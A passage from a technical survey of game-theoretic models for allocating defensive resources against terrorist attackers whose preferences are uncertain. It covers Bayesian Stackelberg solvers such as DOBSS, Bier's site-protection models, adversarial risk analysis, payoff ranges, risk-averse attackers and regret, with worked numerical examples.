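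| | Attacker adapts | Attacker strikes New York or Chicago regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Government plans for an adaptive attacker | $21 million | $21 million |
| Government plans for a non-adaptive attacker | $57 million | $7.5 million |

Planning for an adaptive attacker wastes about $13 million if he does not adapt. The opposite mistake costs about $36 million. The two plans do equally well when

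$$57\,(1-s)+7.5\,s\approx 20.9,$$

which gives $s\approx 0.73$. The government should therefore plan for an adaptive attacker unless it is at least 73 per cent sure that he is non-adaptive.

This was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's main cases. They varied $\lambda$ and the number of top cities among which the non-adaptive attacker chooses at random:

| | Top city only | Top 2 | Top 5 | All 47 |
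|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |

The threshold is 1 in the last column because both beliefs lead to the same spending if the non-adaptive attacker is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas. When protection is cheap, a government that plans for an adaptive attacker can afford to defend many cities well, so it loses little if he does not adapt.

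Shan and Zhuang then varied the budget from zero to $2 billion. The threshold stayed above 0.58 for every combination and was generally highest when the budget was low or high. They acknowledge that it can fall below 0.5 in some extreme cases.

The model assumes that the government and the attacker value the cities alike. An adaptive attacker therefore aims for the loss the government most wants to avoid, so the best plan against him is the maximin defence. The result is good evidence that maximin is a sensible choice when the alternative is to bet on an attacker who ignores defences. The experiment does not test an adaptive attacker whose preferences differ from the government's and are unknown to it. The maximin plan would still hold the expected loss from any single attack to about $21 million, but the experiment does not show how well a plan tailored to his supposed preferences would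 do.

The comparison favors planning for a non-adaptive attacker in one respect, because it assumes the government knows his attack probabilities exactly. A real planner would have to estimate them, and could end up protecting New York and Chicago against an attacker who had already chosen Boston.

### What is it worth to learn the truth?

Regret also measures how much a defender would gain by learning the attacker's payoffs before she acts. In the running example, a defender who covers all targets equally would gain 0.60 by learning that the attacker gets 1.1 from a success at target 1. She would gain only about 0.13 by learning that he gets 1.1 at target 3, because he already attacks where she wants him to.

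In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, Nikoofal and Gümüs compare the value of knowing whether an attacker adapts with the value of knowing which target he prefers. Their adaptive attacker values the targets as the defender does, as in Shan and Zhuang's model. Their non-adaptive attacker chooses his target regardless of the defences, but then adjusts his effort to the protection there. The defender never spends more on a target than it is worth.

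Suppose that two targets are worth 8 and 2 and that the defender knows the attacker is non-adaptive. She multiplies each target's value by the probability that he prefers it, and funds the target with the higher product first. If she is more than 80 per cent sure that he wants the lesser target, she therefore protects that one first. If he actually wants the greater one, the value of knowing this is proportional to the extra money she would have spent on it:

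| Budget | Spent on the greater target without the information | Spent on it with the information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The defender can do little with the information if her budget is tiny, and she doesn't need it if her budget is large enough to protect both targets fully. Nikoofal and Gümüs find that the value of knowing whether the attacker adapts also rises and then falls as the budget grows. Learning either fact has no value if the defender's beliefs already lead her to the right allocation, which can happen even when she is uncertain. In the example, she already protects the greater target first if she thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the attacker wants it.

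In the numerical comparisons, with even odds on both questions, learning whether the attacker adapts was generally more valuable than learning which target he prefers. The defender should spread her money against an adaptive attacker, so that no target is more attractive than the rest, and concentrate it against a non-adaptive one. Using either plan against the wrong attacker leads to large losses. The advantage of learning whether he adapts shrank as attacks became more effective, and it vanished when one target was worth much more than the other. It may also disappear if the attacker is probably non-adaptive and prefers the less valuable target.

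Part of this advantage comes from the assumptions. The adaptive attacker shares the defender's valuations, so she has nothing to learn about his preferences, and Nikoofal and Gümüs set the value of that information to zero whenever she faces him. In an extension with two targets, they allow an adaptive attacker to rank the targets in the opposite order to the defender. Even if she strongly suspects that he prefers the target she values less, she should then always spend something on the one she values more, because protecting that one can divert him to the other. She should protect the less valued target too only if her budget is large enough. Nikoofal and Gümüs leave this attacker out of their comparison of the two facts, although his payoffs are the ones a defender most needs to know.

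## How does a defender plan with probabilities over possible attackers?

A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants can list several possible attackers, give each a probability, and choose the coverage that gives her the highest average payoff. John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse such games in three papers in 1967 and 1968. Game theorists call each possible set of attacker payoffs a type and the defender's probabilities her prior. Only the attacker knows his actual type.

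### The best coverage on average

Suppose that type $\theta$ has probability $p_\theta$ and expects $U_\theta(t,c)$ from attacking target $t$. Each type attacks the target he likes best, so the defender solves

$$\max_c\; \sum_\theta p_\theta\, U_d(t_\theta(c),c), \qquad t_\theta(c)=\mathrm{argmax}_t\; U_\theta(t,c).$$

If there is only one type, the solution is the tailored defence.

In the running example, suppose that three attackers are equally likely. The first always strikes target 1, the second target 2 and the third target 3, whatever the coverage. The defender's average payoff is then $(c_1+2c_2+3c_3)/3$. Coverage adds most to this average at target 3, so she keeps the guard there all the time and leaves the other two targets unguarded. She gets 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, compared with 6/11 under the maximin defence.

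The three probabilities need not be equal. Target 3 is still the best place for the guard if the third attacker is at least two thirds as likely as the second and at least a third as likely as the first. But with the guard there, two attacks in three will be on unguarded targets.

The plan fails if the attackers can switch targets. Suppose each gets 2 from a success at his favourite target and 1 from a success elsewhere. If the guard never leaves target 3, the third attacker also attacks an unguarded target, and the defender always gets 0. Her best coverages are now 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which give her an average payoff of 5/6. This payoff depends on the tie rule, because the second and third attackers are indifferent between their favourite target and target 1. Coverages of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 remove the ties and still give her an average of 0.81.

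| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Average if each attacker strikes only his favourite | Average if his favourite is worth twice the others | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 (maximin) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

### Computing it

The defender's average payoff jumps whenever a small change in coverage makes a type switch targets, so she can't find the best coverage just by making small improvements. One method is to consider every combination of targets the types could attack and, for each, use a linear programme to find the best coverage that would make the types behave that way. Three types and three targets give 27 combinations, but ten types and ten targets give ten billion. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem of committing against several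 types is NP-hard.

*An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) offered a faster method that finds good but not necessarily optimal commitments. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presented an exact method called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). ARMOR, the program for Los Angeles airport, used DOBSS.

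In a patent application, Tambe, Paruchuri and colleagues describe DOBSS as a compact mixed-integer linear programme, which is a linear programme where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Written in terms of coverages, the idea is to solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & \textstyle\sum_\theta p_\theta\, v_\theta \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t q_{\theta t}=1, \qquad q_{\theta t}\in\{0,1\}, \\
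& 0\le a_\theta-U_\theta(t,c)\le M\,(1-q_{\theta t}), \\
& v_\theta\le U_d(t,c)+M\,(1-q_{\theta t})
\end{aligned}$$

for all types and targets at once, using only coverages that her guards can produce. Here $q_{\theta t}$ is 1 if type $\theta$ attacks target $t$ and 0 if he doesn't, $a_\theta$ is the best payoff he can get, and $M$ is a very large number. If $q_{\theta t}$ is 1, the term with $M$ disappears. The second condition then makes target $t$ one of his best choices, and the third limits $v_\theta$ to what the defender gets there. If $q_{\theta t}$ is 0, $M$ is so large that the upper limits have no effect.

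The attacker types don't influence one another, so the programme needs only one yes-or-no variable for each type and target. With four types and ten targets, one programme with 40 of these variables replaces 10,000 separate programmes. The solver may still take a very long time in the worst case, but it can usually rule out many combinations without trying them.

If the attacker's payoffs can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many types. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe addressed this case in their 2011 paper. Given a coverage $c$, the probability of an attack on target $t$ is

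$$h_t(c)=\Pr\bigl[\,U_a(t,c)\ge U_a(s,c)\ \text{for every target } s\,\bigr],$$

and the defender wants to maximise $\sum_t h_t(c)\,U_d(t,c)$. There is rarely a simple formula for $h_t(c)$, but a computer can draw thousands of attackers from the distribution and count how many would choose each target. The defender can then treat the sample as a finite list of types, or use it to test gradual changes in coverage. Either way, her answer is approximate and varies a little with the sample.

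### Why some sites stay undefended

Governments often have to divide money rather than guards among sites. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a government that does this without knowing which site the attacker prefers. Bier (2005) explains the model and its policy implications in a report of the same title.

There are two sites. A successful attack on site $i$ costs the defender $d_i$ and gives the attacker $a_i$, while a failed attack gives both of them 0. The defender's spending determines $p_i$, the probability that an attack on site $i$ succeeds. The attacker sees these probabilities and chooses the site where $a_ip_i$ is larger. She doesn't know $a_1$ and $a_2$, only their probability distribution, so her expected loss is

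$$d_1p_1\Pr(a_1p_1>a_2p_2)+d_2p_2\Pr(a_2p_2>a_1p_1).$$

When the defender spends money on one site, she makes an attack there less likely to succeed but also makes an attack on the other site more likely. She may therefore do best to leave the less valuable site undefended, particularly if the sites' values differ widely and her budget is small.

For example, suppose $d_1$ is 4 and $d_2$ is 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Attacks on an undefended site always succeed, and each dollar spent on a site reduces the chance of success there by the same percentage. The defender should spend everything on site 1 until attacks there succeed only 45 per cent of the time, then divide any remaining money equally between the sites. Just before she starts to protect site 2, there is a 77 per cent chance that the attack will come there. She accepts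 this because leaving site 2 undefended draws attacks away from site 1, where she has more to lose.

A site can even be too secure. Suppose that both sites are worth 1 to the defender and that nothing can stop an attack on site 2. If the attacker's values follow the same distribution as before, her expected loss is

$$1-\frac{p_1}{2}+\frac{p_1^2}{2}.$$

The defender's expected loss is smallest, at 0.875, when attacks on site 1 succeed half the time. If she made site 1 completely safe, every attack would go to site 2 and her expected loss would rise to 1, the same as if she left site 1 undefended. She would therefore refuse this extra protection even if it were free.

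Bier uses these results to criticise American counterterrorism grants. Congress had guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of the money for state preparedness, and 40 per cent of the total was shared equally, regardless of size or risk. Protecting minor targets this way takes money from major ones and may also make attacks on the major ones more likely.

When sites have separate owners, each owner gains by diverting the attacker to someone else's site, so they keep trying to outdo each other's protection. In the model, two owners of similar sites generally spend more than a single government would, and their total cost, counting both spending and losses from attacks, is higher.

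The best defence also depends on the number of sites. If $N$ sites look alike to the defender, each has a $1/N$ chance of being attacked, while the cost of protecting each stays about the same. With enough sites, a government that wants to minimise its losses plus its spending should protect none of them. But it may still be worth protecting a site that stands out, such as the capital's water system in a country with hundreds of small ones. The defender therefore benefits most from intelligence that narrows the likely targets to a few.

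### Deterrence and publicity

The attacker in this model always attacks one of the sites. Bier also considers an attacker with an outside option worth $K$, who attacks only if $a_ip_i$ exceeds $K$ for at least one site. $K$ may include the cost of mounting an attack, the retaliation he expects, or what he could gain by attacking another country. Protecting sites can then deter him from attacking at all, as well as divert him to another site.

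A higher $K$ can raise or lower the best level of spending. If $K$ is low, raising it makes protection more useful, because more attackers are close to giving up. If $K$ is already high, an attack is unlikely and further protection would probably go unused. This is why countries spend little on defending against their allies. In Bier's view, the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that al-Qaeda's $K$ was lower than people had thought, which is why spending on defence rose afterwards. If there are too many sites to protect, raising $K$ through retaliation, intelligence or aid may work better than protecting each site.

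Bier and colleagues also find that the defender prefers to make her allocation public. As with commitment in a security game, this may let her steer the attacker towards a site where he does less damage. If she has spent the money badly, however, she may prefer to keep the allocation secret.

Bier notes several limits to this result. It assumes that protection can be divided into any amount, however small, but a flight either has an air marshal or doesn't, so it helps to keep secret which flights have one. Secrecy can also help if the attacker doesn't know what the sites are worth and treats heavy protection as a sign of value. Computer security teams use decoy machines to exploit this kind of ignorance. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them brings prestige, so publicizing strong defenses would attract them.

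### How uncertainty changes the allocation

Powell's 2007 article considers four cases, and in the last one the defender does not know which targets the attacker prefers. In one of the other cases, the sites are independent. In another, the defender can also spend on measures that protect every site at once, such as border defence. In the remaining case, some threats are natural, such as new diseases. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, notes that Powell considers only two types of attacker, for example military and political terrorists.

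The defender's best plan depends on her prior over attacker types, as an example with two types shows. In the running example, suppose one attacker gets 1 from a success at any target, while the other gets 2 at target 1 and 1 elsewhere. If the second has probability $p$, equal coverage gives the defender an average of $1-2p/3$, because the first attacks target 3 and the second attacks target 1. Covering targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives her 0.6 against either attacker. She should therefore cover the targets equally if $p$ is below 0.6 and use the other plan if $p$ is above 0.6. Both plans again rely on the tie rule.

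A defender who knows the attacker's preferences can base her allocation on his values alone, as in Powell's model. Wang finds that as her uncertainty grows, her own values should play a larger part. In one example, the defender knows about only one attribute, and on that attribute target 1 appeals to the attacker and target 2 does not. Because the attacker may also care about something she hasn't thought of, target 2 should get more than half of her budget if she values it highly enough.

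Another of Wang's examples shows that a defender who is more certain of the attacker's preferences may expect a larger loss. This happens if she becomes surer that he wants the target she values much more than the other. She can concentrate her money on that target, but an attack on it is now more likely. Knowing his preferences doesn't harm her, because she would do worse against this attacker if she planned for a different one.

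### Where the probabilities come from

Severe terrorist attacks are too rare to give a reliable estimate of attackers' preferences, so planners have to ask experts. Many intelligence analysts have no training in assigning numerical weights to an attacker's goals, but they can rank targets by how attractive they think he would find them. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) converts such rankings into probabilities.

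They assume that the attacker scores each city $i$ on several attributes and adds up the scores:

$$U_i=\sum_j w_j\,u_{ij}+w_0\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the city's score on attribute $j$, such as population, and $w_j$ is the weight the attacker gives that attribute. The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The last term represents an attribute that matters to the attacker but that the defender doesn't know about. Its score $\varepsilon_i$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 for each city. Wang's dissertation proves that with this term, and a prior that allows every combination of weights, every target has some chance of being attacked no matter how much the defender spends on it.

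Wang and Bier find the weights by probabilistic inversion, which means finding a probability distribution over the weights that reproduces the experts' rankings. If two of three experts rank target 2 as more attractive than target 1, the distribution must make target 2 more attractive with probability 2/3. Many distributions may satisfy this condition, so they choose the one closest to a starting distribution, which can be chosen to favour no particular weights.

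Wang and Bier tried the method on ten American urban areas, using rankings they made up for two hypothetical experts. The first expert ranked New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington as the most attractive targets, in that order, and put Houston last. The second chose Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston, and put Philadelphia last. Wang and Bier first used only population and expected property loss as known attributes, then added yearly flights and traffic on the busiest bridge.

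| Average weight on the unknown attribute | Population and property loss only | With flights and bridge traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical expert 1 | 31% | 24% |
| Hypothetical expert 2 | 40% | 18% |

A high weight on the unknown attribute is a sign that the defender's list of attributes doesn't explain the expert's ranking well. Without the transport data, the model allocated a lot of money to Philadelphia because of its large population, even though the second expert considered it the least attractive city. It also allocated more to Washington than to San Francisco, contrary to the first expert's ranking. Adding the transport data corrected the order of those two cities and brought the allocation much closer to the second expert's ranking.

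The lower weights show that the model fits the rankings better, but not that the rankings are right about any terrorist. Probabilistic inversion also treats disagreement among experts as uncertainty about the attacker. If two experts in three favour Chicago, that is weak evidence that the attacker favours it with probability 2/3, especially if the experts have all read the same intelligence reports.

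A defender may have more urgent needs than learning more about the attacker's preferences. Wang extends the model to include attackers' capabilities, such as money and technical skill, and concludes that a defender who is highly uncertain about these generally does not need a precise assessment of what the attacker wants.

### What does the attacker believe?

Harsanyi's method is more demanding if the attacker can't see the defence, because the attacker then has to predict what the defender will do, which depends partly on her beliefs about him. Harsanyi's solution assumes that both players start from the same prior and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

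Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call the assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism because it would require the two sides to reveal their true beliefs about each other, which they try to hide. The objection is weaker in a commitment model, where the attacker observes the coverage.

Adversarial risk analysis advises only the defender. She estimates the probability of each attack by imagining the attacker's decision. She assigns probability distributions to his payoffs, his estimates of success and his beliefs about what she will do. A computer then draws thousands of simulated attackers from these distributions, works out the best choice for each, and counts how many choose each attack.

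The hardest part for the defender is estimating what the attacker believes about her. She can model how he might analyse her decision, then how he thinks she analyses his, and so on. When she has no more information to add, she stops and uses a distribution that favours no particular answer. Rios and Rios Insua say she should then check whether her decision depends on that distribution. If it does, she needs more intelligence before relying on the result.

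In one example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. An attempted hijacking succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. With marshals, the government gets 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Without them, the corresponding payoffs are 100 and 10. The government believes it faces one class of terrorist with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each class, the first attempted a hijacking 84 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent, for an overall probability of about 75 per cent. The government's expected payoff is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

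This decision is not very sensitive to the estimate. If $q$ is the probability of an attempt, marshals are better when

$$80-8q>100-72q, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad q>0.31.$$

The government could therefore be badly wrong about the terrorists and still make the right choice.

A second example depends much more on the guess. A defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. The probability that an attack on a site fails equals that site's share. She believes the attacker overestimates the share at site 1. She can move resources before he attacks, and he will see how much she moves but not how much each site had originally. Rios and Rios Insua calculate that she should move 15 per cent of the total from site 1 to site 2, leaving shares of 35 and 65 per cent. They give a 94 per cent probability that he then attacks site 2, so she expects about a 63 per cent chance of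 stopping him.

If she split her resources equally, she would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping him, whatever he believed. Moving resources raises that chance by 13 percentage points if she is right about his beliefs. If she is wrong and he attacks site 1, her chance of stopping him falls to 35 per cent.

### The prior is also a guess

Adversarial risk analysis partly answers Harsanyi's objection that it is hard to assign probabilities to an opponent's actions. The defender can derive these probabilities from the attacker's goals and beliefs instead of guessing them directly. But she still has to choose probability distributions for those goals and beliefs.

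If the defender's list of attacker types is right, she loses little from small errors in their probabilities. In the two-type example, if she thinks the second attacker has a probability of 0.59 when the right figure is 0.65, she covers the targets equally and averages 0.57 instead of 0.6. But if the payoffs on her list are slightly wrong, an attacker may switch to another target, and she can lose far more. Adding more types helps only if they resemble the attacker she faces.

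Equal probabilities are not neutral either, because they depend on how the defender divides up the possibilities. In the example with three attackers who each strike only one target, she kept the guard at target 3. Suppose she now lists four groups that would strike target 1, one that would strike target 2 and one that would strike target 3. If she treats all six as equally likely, an attack on target 1 has probability 2/3, and she should keep the guard there all the time, even though she has learned nothing new about any of the groups. The maximin defence would be the same with either list, and methods that use only ranges of payoffs also avoid choosing these probabilities.

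## How does a defender plan when only ranges of payoffs are known?

A defender may be confident that a success at some target is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 to the attacker, yet have no idea which values in that range are more likely. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) models a defender who has only such ranges for the attacker's payoffs. She knows her own payoffs exactly, and for each target she knows the lowest and highest payoffs the attacker could get with and without a guard. She chooses the coverage that gives her the best result against whichever attacker within those ranges would be worst for her.

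### Which targets might he attack?

For any coverage, the ranges give a lowest and a highest expected payoff for the attacker at each target:

$$\underline U_a(t,c)=(1-c_t)\,\underline U_a^u(t)+c_t\,\underline U_a^c(t), \qquad \overline U_a(t,c)=(1-c_t)\,\overline U_a^u(t)+c_t\,\overline U_a^c(t).$$

Whatever his real payoffs are, he can get at least $R(c)=\max_t \underline U_a(t,c)$ by choosing the right target. He will therefore never attack a target where even his highest expected payoff is below $R(c)$. All the others are possible targets, and Kiekintveld and colleagues call them the potential attack set:

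$$\Lambda(c)=\{t:\ \overline U_a(t,c)\ge R(c)\}.$$

The defender maximises her worst result over this set:

$$\max_c\ \min_{t\in\Lambda(c)} U_d(t,c).$$

Maximin has the same form, except that it takes the worst result over all targets. Ranges can help her only by ruling targets out.

In the running example, suppose the attacker gets 0 if the guard stops him and between 0.9 and 1.1 for a success at any target. The best coverages are then about 0.384, 0.370 and 0.247:

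| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's expected payoff | 0.55 to 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Defender's expected payoff | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The attacker can always get at least 0.68 at target 3. He can get no more than that at target 1, so slightly more coverage at target 1 rules it out. The defender is then guaranteed 54/73, or about 0.74, compared with 6/11, or about 0.55, under maximin. Equal coverage, which is the tailored defence if all his values are exactly 1, would guarantee her only 1/3 against the same attackers.

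### When the ranges stop helping

Now suppose that the attacker's value for each target lies between $1-r$ and $1+r$. The defender would like him to attack target 3. To be sure he prefers it to target $i$, she needs

$$(1+r)(1-c_i)\le(1-r)(1-c_3).$$

If $r$ is small, she can rule out both target 1 and target 2 in this way. Making both conditions exact and using up her one guard gives $c_3=(1-3r)/(3-r)$, which guarantees her

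$$\frac{3(1-3r)}{3-r}.$$

As $r$ grows, ruling out two targets takes too much coverage away from target 3. She does better to accept an attack on either target 2 or target 3 and rule out only target 1. If both possible targets give her $v$, their coverages are $v/2$ and $v/3$, and the condition for target 1 leads to

$$v=\frac{6(1-r)}{7+3r}.$$

Both formulas give 3/4 at $r=1/11$, and the second is higher for larger $r$. It falls to the maximin value of 6/11 when $11(1-r)=7+3r$, so $r=2/7$. If she can be wrong by more than about 29 per cent, knowing the ranges guarantees her no more than maximin does.

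| Possible error $r$ | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Targets he might attack | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.356, 0.356, 0.288 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.384, 0.370, 0.247 | 2, 3 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.474, 0.316, 0.211 | 2, 3 | 0.63 |
| 29% or more | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.55 |

A quicker way to find the threshold is to compare the attacker's expected payoffs under the maximin coverages. He expects at most $(1+r)\times 5/11$ from target 1 and at least $(1-r)\times 9/11$ from target 3, and these are equal when $r=2/7$. The ranges are therefore useful only if the defender can rule out that a success at target 1 is worth 1.8 times as much to the attacker as a success at target 3.

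The same test works in any game where guards can cover single targets freely. The defender computes the maximin coverage and checks whether the ranges rule out an attack on any target it protects. If so, she can move some of that target's protection to the targets the attacker might choose. Otherwise, she cannot improve her guarantee. To improve it, she would have to take coverage from some target and still rule out an attack there, but removing coverage makes that target more attractive to the attacker, and the targets that gain coverage become less attractive.

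Even rough ranges can be very valuable when a maximin plan wastes guards. The earlier fourth target, where stopping an attack is worth only 0.1 to the defender, cut her maximin guarantee to about 0.08. If she knows that a successful attack there is worth at most 0.6 to the attacker, and that success at any other target is worth between 0.9 and 1.1, she can leave the fourth target unguarded. The attacker can get 0.68 at target 3, so he will not attack the fourth, and her guarantee is still 0.74.

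### Small errors and nearly optimal attackers

Planning with ranges also removes the sudden losses that tiny errors cause under the tailored defence. If the defender plans for errors up to $r$, her guarantee approaches 1 smoothly as $r$ shrinks.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* proves a similar result for commitment games in general. The follower's reply may fall short of his best by up to $\delta$, an allowance that covers small errors about his payoffs as well as mistakes in observing the leader or working out a reply. Under a mild condition, the leader's guaranteed payoff changes continuously for small $\delta$ and approaches the usual commitment value as $\delta$ goes to zero. Computing her best strategy is much harder than in the ordinary game, and even finding a close approximation is NP-hard. Bulinski and colleagues recommend this cautious approach because of the ties they found, but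 acknowledge that the methods don't scale.

Other recent papers study cautious planning under different unknowns. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), a leader faces several followers and assumes they will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her. *Where to Hide the Traps* covers an attacker who strikes several places at once, with known values for each place but an uncertain rule for combining them.

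### Computing the guarantee

Security games with payoff ranges avoid this difficulty because each payoff depends only on the attacked target and its coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues choose a payoff $D$ and calculate how much coverage the defender needs to guarantee it. If this requires more guards than she has, they lower $D$, and otherwise they raise it.

For a given $D$, the method tries each target in turn as the one that gives the attacker his guaranteed payoff $R$. This target gets just enough coverage to leave the defender with $D$ if he attacks it:

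$$c_t=\frac{D-U_d^u(t)}{U_d^c(t)-U_d^u(t)}.$$

That fixes $R$. The method then gives every other target either enough coverage to leave the defender with $D$ if it is attacked or enough to rule out an attack there, whichever is less. It also checks that no other target guarantees the attacker more than $R$.

Suppose the payoff estimates in the running example can be off by up to 10 per cent, and the defender wants to guarantee herself 0.7. She needs coverage of 0.233 at target 3, which guarantees the attacker at least 0.69 for attacking there. She also needs 0.35 at target 2 to make an attack there acceptable to her, and 0.373 at target 1 to rule out an attack there. The total is 0.956, so one guard is enough. A guarantee of 0.8 would need coverage of 0.267, 0.4 and 0.4, which is too much for one guard. Searching between 0.7 and 0.8 leads to a guarantee of 0.74.

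The method's running time grows only with the square of the number of targets. In tests, it solved random games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact solver needed for 300 targets.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also measured how much this caution lowers the defender's payoff. They generated 200 games and gradually widened the ranges around the attacker's true payoffs. The defender's payoff against the attacker she had originally expected fell slightly, but she gained a guaranteed minimum payoff against every attacker in the ranges. That minimum was high when the ranges were narrow.

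The method did well even in games where the defender knew the full probability distribution of each payoff. Kiekintveld and colleagues replaced each distribution with a range centred on its mean and compared the results with those of the best sampling method from their earlier work. The ranges did better when the payoffs followed uniform distributions and slightly worse when they followed normal distributions. Tailoring the plan to the average payoffs did poorly in every case. The comparison slightly favours the ranges, because the researchers tried eight widths in each setting and reported the best, whereas a real defender would have to choose a width before knowing how well it worked.

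### How many values can be wrong at once?

The guarantee of 0.74 allows for errors at all three targets, in whichever directions hurt the defender most, which may be too pessimistic. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, also give the attacker's valuations only as ranges, but they add a limit on the total error across targets, known in robust optimisation as a budget of uncertainty. They apply the model to dividing a security budget among real targets.

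In the running example, suppose that at most one of the attacker's three values differs from 1, by up to 10 per cent. The most dangerous error is that target 3 is worth only 0.9 to him, because he might switch to either of the other targets. The defender can prevent the switch with coverages of 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14, which guarantee her 6/7, or about 0.86.

| Errors she allows for | Guaranteed payoff against those errors | Loss if all his values are 1 after all |
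|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Two or three | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The last column shows what she gives up for robustness if her original estimates turn out to be right. Allowing for a third error doesn't increase this loss, because a third error can do no harm beyond that from overrating target 3 and underrating target 1.

A small budget of uncertainty makes sense if errors in the payoffs are unrelated, because they are then unlikely to combine in the worst possible way. It makes less sense for a program like IRIS, where one mistaken attribute can make the payoffs for many flights wrong at once.

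### Attackers who dislike risk

Sometimes the defender knows what the attacker could gain and lose but not how he feels about taking risks. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, cite research concluding that terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, are risk-averse. The finding concerns the planners, who have limited resources, rather than the people who carry out the attacks.

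In one of their examples, a defender has one guard and two targets. The attacker loses 1 if the guard stops him at either target, and gains 1 from a success at target 1 or 2 from a success at target 2. If the guard covers target 1 with probability 0.4 and target 2 with probability 0.6, the attacker's average payoff is 0.2 at both. An attacker who dislikes risk prefers target 1, where he has a better chance of a smaller gain. If the defender gets 1 for stopping any attack but loses 10 from a success at target 1 and 1 from a success at target 2, her average payoff is then −5.6. She had expected 0.2, because the tie rule assumed he would attack target 2. By always guarding target 1, she would have got −1.

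Qian and colleagues assume that the attacker converts every payoff $x$ into a subjective value $u(x)$ and maximises the average of $u$. The defender knows only that $u$ is increasing, that $u(0)=0$, and that each extra unit of payoff adds no more value than the one before. She plans for whichever such function is worst for her.

Ranges alone cannot express this knowledge well, because they ignore that the same function applies at every target. Suppose the attacker would gain 1 or lose 2 at target 1, and gain 2 or lose 1 at target 2, and both targets have coverage of 1/2. Any attacker who prefers more to less chooses target 2. But if the defender put a separate range of plus or minus 1 around each payoff, she would have to treat both targets as possible choices.

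In the running example, risk aversion makes no difference if the attacker gets 1 from a success at any target and 0 otherwise. Every attack has the same two possible payoffs, so he attacks wherever he is most likely to succeed. If a success at target 1 gives him 2, he values it between one and two times as much as a success elsewhere, depending on how risk-averse he is. With coverages close to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the defender can still guarantee herself nearly 0.6. She must cover target 3 slightly less than target 2 so that he prefers target 3.

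To solve larger games, Qian and colleagues also search for the fewest guards that can guarantee a given payoff. They first protect every target well enough to reach that payoff. Then they find the targets that no risk-averse attacker would choose and reduce the coverage of each until such an attacker might choose it. This method solved a game with 50 targets in about two minutes, while a standard solver had needed about 15 minutes for a game with three targets.

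In random games with 50 targets, this defence did best, followed by one based on ranges, then maximin, then the tailored defence. The order was the same whether the attacker picked among his possible targets at random or chose the one worst for the defender. All the test attackers were of the kind the new method was designed for, so the results show the value of knowing that an attacker dislikes risk, but they don't test whether real attackers do.

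The advantage disappeared as the two sides' payoffs became exactly opposed. Qian and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the best defence against an attacker with an unknown dislike of risk is maximin, because the attacker might be indifferent to risk, and such an attacker already holds the defender to her maximin value. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* uses a broader description of risk, under which the follower, here the attacker, may strictly prefer randomising to any single action, so it is no longer enough to check his actions one by one.

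### Minimising regret

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, argue that planning for the worst payoff is too conservative, because it ignores how much the defender could have achieved. They propose minimising her largest possible regret instead:

$$\min_c\ \max_{U_a}\ \bigl[\,V(U_a)-U_d(t^*(c),c)\,\bigr],$$

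where $U_a$ can be any payoffs within the ranges and $V(U_a)$ is what she could have got by knowing them.

They give an example with one guard and three targets, where the attacker gains between 0 and 10 from a success and loses between 0 and 4 if the guard stops him:
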